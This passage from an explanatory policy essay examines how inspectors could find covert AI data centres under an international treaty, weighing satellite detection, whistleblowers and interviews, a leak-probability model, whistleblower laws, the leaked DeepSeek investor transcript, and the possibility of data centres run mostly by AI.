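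Data centres are also much more common than secret nuclear plants, so analysts have more examples to learn from. Epoch AI has described 99 sites, with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. But a search would also turn up many legal data centres, and factories with similar equipment, that analysts would have to rule out. Software might help, although the Federation of American Scientists considers automatic detection of data centres mostly conceptual so far.

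Analysts would also have less time to identify an AI data centre. They often needed years to recognise hidden nuclear plants, but Baker notes that every weapons programme whose undeclared sites inspectors had missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Companies now build large data centres in under two years, and xAI reportedly built its first in Memphis in 122 days. An owner could finish training a model before analysts had worked out what the building was.

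Even when analysts recognise a data centre, they may not know what its owner uses it for. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and companies often rent them to one another under secret contracts. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them to run models, not train them. That information came from people familiar with the plans. Satellites could later show whether DeepSeek had installed enough cooling for so many chips, but not whether it was training models on them.

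## Insiders as a source on hidden AI facilities

The people who build, supply and run a covert data centre could reveal where it is and what its owner uses it for, which satellites often cannot do. Most recent proposals for AI treaties therefore include a role for whistleblowers. But a data centre needs far fewer people than Iraq's bomb programme did, and AI is taking over much of the work of the researchers who would know the most.

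### Who would know what

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the people who would know about undeclared computing power. They include the officials who order the project, construction workers, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, the engineers who set up the chips, AI researchers, and finance, procurement and legal clerks. Mauricio Baker, the paper's first author, also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear inspections.

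Builders and electricians would know the address, the size of the halls and the power capacity, often before a satellite could photograph any cooling equipment. Like the Yugoslav engineers at Tarmiya, they might not know what the building was for. A cooling technician could say how much heat the machines gave off and whether they ran day and night. Someone at a chip supplier would know the type and number of chips, but might have only a front company's address.

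An AI researcher could explain what model the owner was training, but might work remotely and never learn where the chips were. An electrician could give inspectors their first lead to the site without being able to say what it was for. A clerk who paid both the electricity bills and the researchers' salaries might be able to connect the site to the project.

An owner could reduce the number of witnesses by secretly misusing a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues leave builders and chip suppliers off their list of potential witnesses to this kind of violation, since those people would have done nothing unusual. Hiding a new building increases the number of witnesses. For example, employees of the few companies able to build an underwater site could talk.

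### What treaty proposals ask of insiders

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Five would protect whistleblowers, four would use human intelligence or interviews, two would monitor where AI researchers work, and six would use satellites. Of the three proposals that do not use insiders, one would look for hidden chips with satellites, aircraft and electricity records, and the other two include none of the detection methods listed in the paper.

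These figures show that the idea is popular, but not how much each proposal depends on it. They also overstate the agreement between researchers, because two of the five proposals have the same first author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. Only those two proposals would monitor researchers' employment.

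*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a satellite could not pick out a cluster that small. The signatories would use whistleblowers, supply records, intelligence agencies and inspections to look for existing chips. They would also use whistleblowers and interviews to check that nobody was doing banned research.

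*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives whistleblowers the highest priority among eight measures against covert research projects. Whistleblowers might receive money, as well as asylum for themselves and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at chemical plants. Undercover investigators could pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts.

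Baker and colleagues propose a way for a whistleblower to communicate with inspectors in a state that watches its own staff. The state would regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who the whistleblower was. Encrypted messages would not be enough, because a camera could film the screen or the state could have tampered with the computer.

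During the visit, inspectors would ask each employee to check the state's declarations about his or her own work. This could expose a violation that the employee did not know about. For example, an engineer who had installed 20,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed 10,000. Employees would do the check on a screen that no one else could see, which would keep the company's secrets from the inspectors and also protect employees from the company.

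The state might send impostors to the interviews, or keep the most knowledgeable people at home. Inspectors could check research papers and social media for people who hadn't been sent, and ask those who came questions that someone in their job should be able to answer. Interviews would be hard to use with the largest suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, has around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose which ones to interview.

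### Baker's qualified optimism, and the objections

Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought they were "likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. A government could use a small group of carefully vetted people, watch them closely and tell each as little as possible.

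Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. They estimate that satellites can usually detect data centres of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. They think outsiders can't rule out the existence of sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners are trying to hide them. Insiders would be most useful for finding sites too small for satellites to recognise, but those sites also have the fewest insiders.

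Baker reached a more hopeful conclusion in the 2023 study, under the heading "Qualified optimism", but it concerned chips rather than people. Mechanisms built into advanced AI chips would let inspectors check what the chips had been doing. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the remaining problems of secrecy, cost and law would be no worse than those that governments had overcome in nuclear arms control. Researchers would first have to develop affordable methods that did not expose companies' secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

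A covert data centre might use chips that never had such mechanisms, or whose mechanisms the owner had disabled. To address this, Baker proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards, with cameras and spot checks, so that few could disappear. This would not account for chips that companies had already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the others, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

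The chip-based methods are also not ready. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that owners could probably get around them until researchers had made substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. An early treaty would therefore have to rely heavily on insiders, even though nobody knows how well that would work.

### A model of leaks

A simple formula shows how much the number of insiders matters. If each of N people has the same small chance p of exposing a secret in any year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it within t years is

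1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

Grimes (2016) used a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. His model treats leaks as random events spread over time, as he explains in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The two models give nearly the same answer when N × p is small.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. His lowest estimate, a yearly leak rate of about 4 in a million per person, came from the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people could have exposed it and that it had lasted about six years. A scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved about 500 people, gave a rate of about 245 in a million.

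The table applies both rates to Iraq and to three imaginary data centres. The figure of 500 staff is close to the 529 contributors that Meta listed for its Llama 3 model, according to Baker and colleagues, though such lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres.

| Secret project | People | Years | Chance of exposure at the low rate | Chance of exposure at the high rate |
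|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, using Davis and Kay's workforce | 27,000 | 10 | 67% | Almost 100% |
| Iraq, if only 5,000 people knew enough | 5,000 | 10 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| Data centre, including builders and suppliers | 3,000 | 2 | 2% | 77% |
| Data centre, researchers and operators only | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 22% |
| Data centre run mostly by AI | 20 | 2 | 0.02% | 1% |

The results for data centres depend almost entirely on the chosen rate. With 500 people, the chance of exposure would reach 50 percent after about 340 years at the low rate, but in less than six years at the high rate. That range is too wide to be of much use to an inspector. But the formula does show that cutting the number of people or years by 90 percent reduces a small risk by about 90 percent.

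The Iraqi case does not show which rate is more accurate. If 27,000 people could have exposed the programme, the low rate gives about a one-in-three chance that all of them would keep quiet until the 1991 war, as they apparently did, while the high rate makes this almost impossible. But most of those people probably knew too little to expose anything, and one case is not enough to test either rate.

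Grimes took the leak rates in his model from secrets that had come out, so they may be too high for secrets in general. All three secrets were also American, and an engineer in Iraq under Saddam Hussein risked far more by talking than an FBI employee did. The model assumes that insiders act independently, but a cruel manager or a new law might push several of them to talk at once, and the arrest of one could silence the rest. It also treats every leak as an exposure, yet Gsponer's public warning about Iraq in 1980 exposed nothing because hardly anyone listened.

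The size of the workforce also changes. Builders leave after a year or two but remember what they saw, so the number of people who could talk keeps growing. Grimes's original formula was wrong for cases where that number changes, and he published a *Correction* (2016), which left his results for constant numbers unchanged.

### What the law offers a whistleblower

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Scher puts the total paid since 2010 at more than $2 billion. But the programme covers only violations of securities law. An engineer might qualify if a company had lied to its investors about a data centre, but probably not if it had only hidden the building from treaty inspectors.

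California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an electrician or a cooling technician would have to rely on the state's more general laws.

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive forbids retaliation and protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, so it could cover much of the workforce at a data centre. However, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could say that a secret project serves one of those purposes.

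These laws would do little for an engineer in a closed state whose own government ran the data centre, because they depend on courts and regulators that can overrule an employer. Foreign governments could offer asylum, money and a safe way to make contact, but the engineer would have to be able to reach them and get relatives out of the country. A treaty could oblige every member to protect whistleblowers, but a government already breaking the treaty would have little reason to keep that promise.

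Money may also matter less to insiders than the designers of these programmes assume. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) drew its cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 percent apparently acted for moral reasons, often along with other motives. Only 13 percent reported anonymously, and 13 percent received death threats. The sample leaves out people who stayed unknown or never spoke up, so it probably exaggerates the share of whistleblowers willing to give their names. If moral conviction is usually necessary, a government could keep many engineers quiet by persuading them that the secret project protects their country.

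### The DeepSeek transcript

An insider's leaked remarks can give outsiders information about a company's AI chips. In July 2026, a transcript spread online of a private session in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had received roughly 16,000 Huawei AI chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest type.

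Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. Huawei's specifications broadly supported the ratio of four to one. Sixteen thousand chips would fill about 42 of Huawei's large computing units and use about 23 megawatts. They estimated that this many chips was enough to answer DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training that refines a model. The transcript did not show that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for its latest model's initial training, which takes far more computation.

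The ratio could also mislead someone who did not know what the chips were for. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that eight to ten Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip in training a leading model. For that purpose, 16,000 Huawei chips would match 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips, at most half of what Liang's figure suggests. He may have been right about running models, but an analyst who used his ratio to estimate how large a model DeepSeek could train would have overestimated it.

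No satellite could have counted those chips so directly. But the leak, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham describe it, gives no address, so it was not a first lead to any building. If DeepSeek had spread the chips over three sites of about 8 megawatts each, all three would fall below the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. Liang was also describing the business to potential investors, not hiding it from inspectors, and the owner of a covert data centre would have no reason to hold such a meeting.

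The evidence that the transcript is genuine is indirect. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round, and that Liang was frustrated because confidential discussions had become public. This suggests the leak was real but does not confirm every number in the transcript.

### Will AI make human sources more valuable?

In March 2026, the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published a paper by Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and runs agents). *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) argues that AI will make human sources more important, and gives three reasons.

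Competition is one reason human sources could still give a country an advantage. AI makes it cheaper to collect and analyse satellite pictures and other technical intelligence, so more countries will be able to do it well. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers with statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s, but now every serious gambler has such models and the advantage comes from human judgment again. An agent could similarly give a country information that its rivals' machines can't collect, such as a leader's intentions or files on a computer with no outside connection.

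Mulligan also expects AI to fill other sources with false information. If a government used AI to fake ten telephone calls for every important one its officials made, an eavesdropper could no longer tell which were real, but an agent in the office might know which calls had taken place. The owner of a covert data centre could similarly hide real orders for chips among fake ones.

Third, AI may make electronic messages less secure by making it easier to fake voices or break into computers. Spies would then have more use for old methods such as leaving a package at an agreed place.

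Mulligan also gives strong reasons to doubt human sources. AI makes it easier to fabricate intelligence, which was already a serious problem in Iraq. A fabricator once needed a good memory and a talent for storytelling, but can now ask a language model for a consistent story and supporting documents. Cameras and face recognition make it much harder for an agent to meet a case officer unnoticed. If AI systems replace the people who have access to secrets, there will be fewer people to recruit.

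Mulligan replies that one good source may be worth more when sources are rare. This is true for an agency that already has a source, but inspectors also need to know how likely they are to find one inside a covert data centre. Mulligan's former profession might also incline him towards the argument.

However, AI researchers may be unusually willing to talk. Mulligan notes that many feel conflicted about their work, and some care more about the danger of AI than about which country leads. He suggests telling them that only the United States will develop AI safely. This argument might persuade fewer researchers if they thought American companies were being reckless too.

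AI might also help to test what insiders say. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in practice. Even at 98 percent accuracy, if inspectors questioned 10,000 researchers, ten of whom were hiding something, the system would probably catch all ten but would also wrongly flag about 200 honest people. Scher favours sponsoring research on lie detection because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

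### A data centre with few people

AI already does a growing share of AI research, and Scher expects that AI may do most or all of this research by the time governments sign a treaty. A secret project might then need only a few trusted people to direct it, and at either of Grimes's rates, a leak from so small a group would be very unlikely.

Baker and colleagues think that some people would remain, because leaders would still have to approve the project and workers would have to build and maintain the data centre. These people would mostly know about the building rather than the research, so they could help inspectors find the site but might not be able to explain what its owner was doing there.

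Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheater would then need someone to remove this training or build a system without it, and that person could inform others, though the job might take only one engineer. An AI system in a data centre cut off from the internet would also have no way to send its report.

### Would relying on insiders avoid mass surveillance?

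Relying on people to come forward is much less intrusive than reading everyone's messages. Baker and colleagues would limit the programme further, to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months and to questions that both sides had agreed in advance, so most people would never come into contact with it.

Scher also lists more intrusive measures, including monitoring software on the work computers of researchers at risky organisations and the interception of communications. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most powerful AI, but the figure could range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether it includes all software engineers. Monitoring the jobs of 10,000 specialists would affect one small profession, but if AI progress came to depend less on rare skills or large numbers of chips, inspectors would have to watch many more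 people to get the same assurance.

A government that feared whistleblowers would have a strong reason to monitor its own engineers, their families and anyone they met. Offering rewards for leaks could therefore lead a closed state to increase its surveillance, even if inspectors did none.
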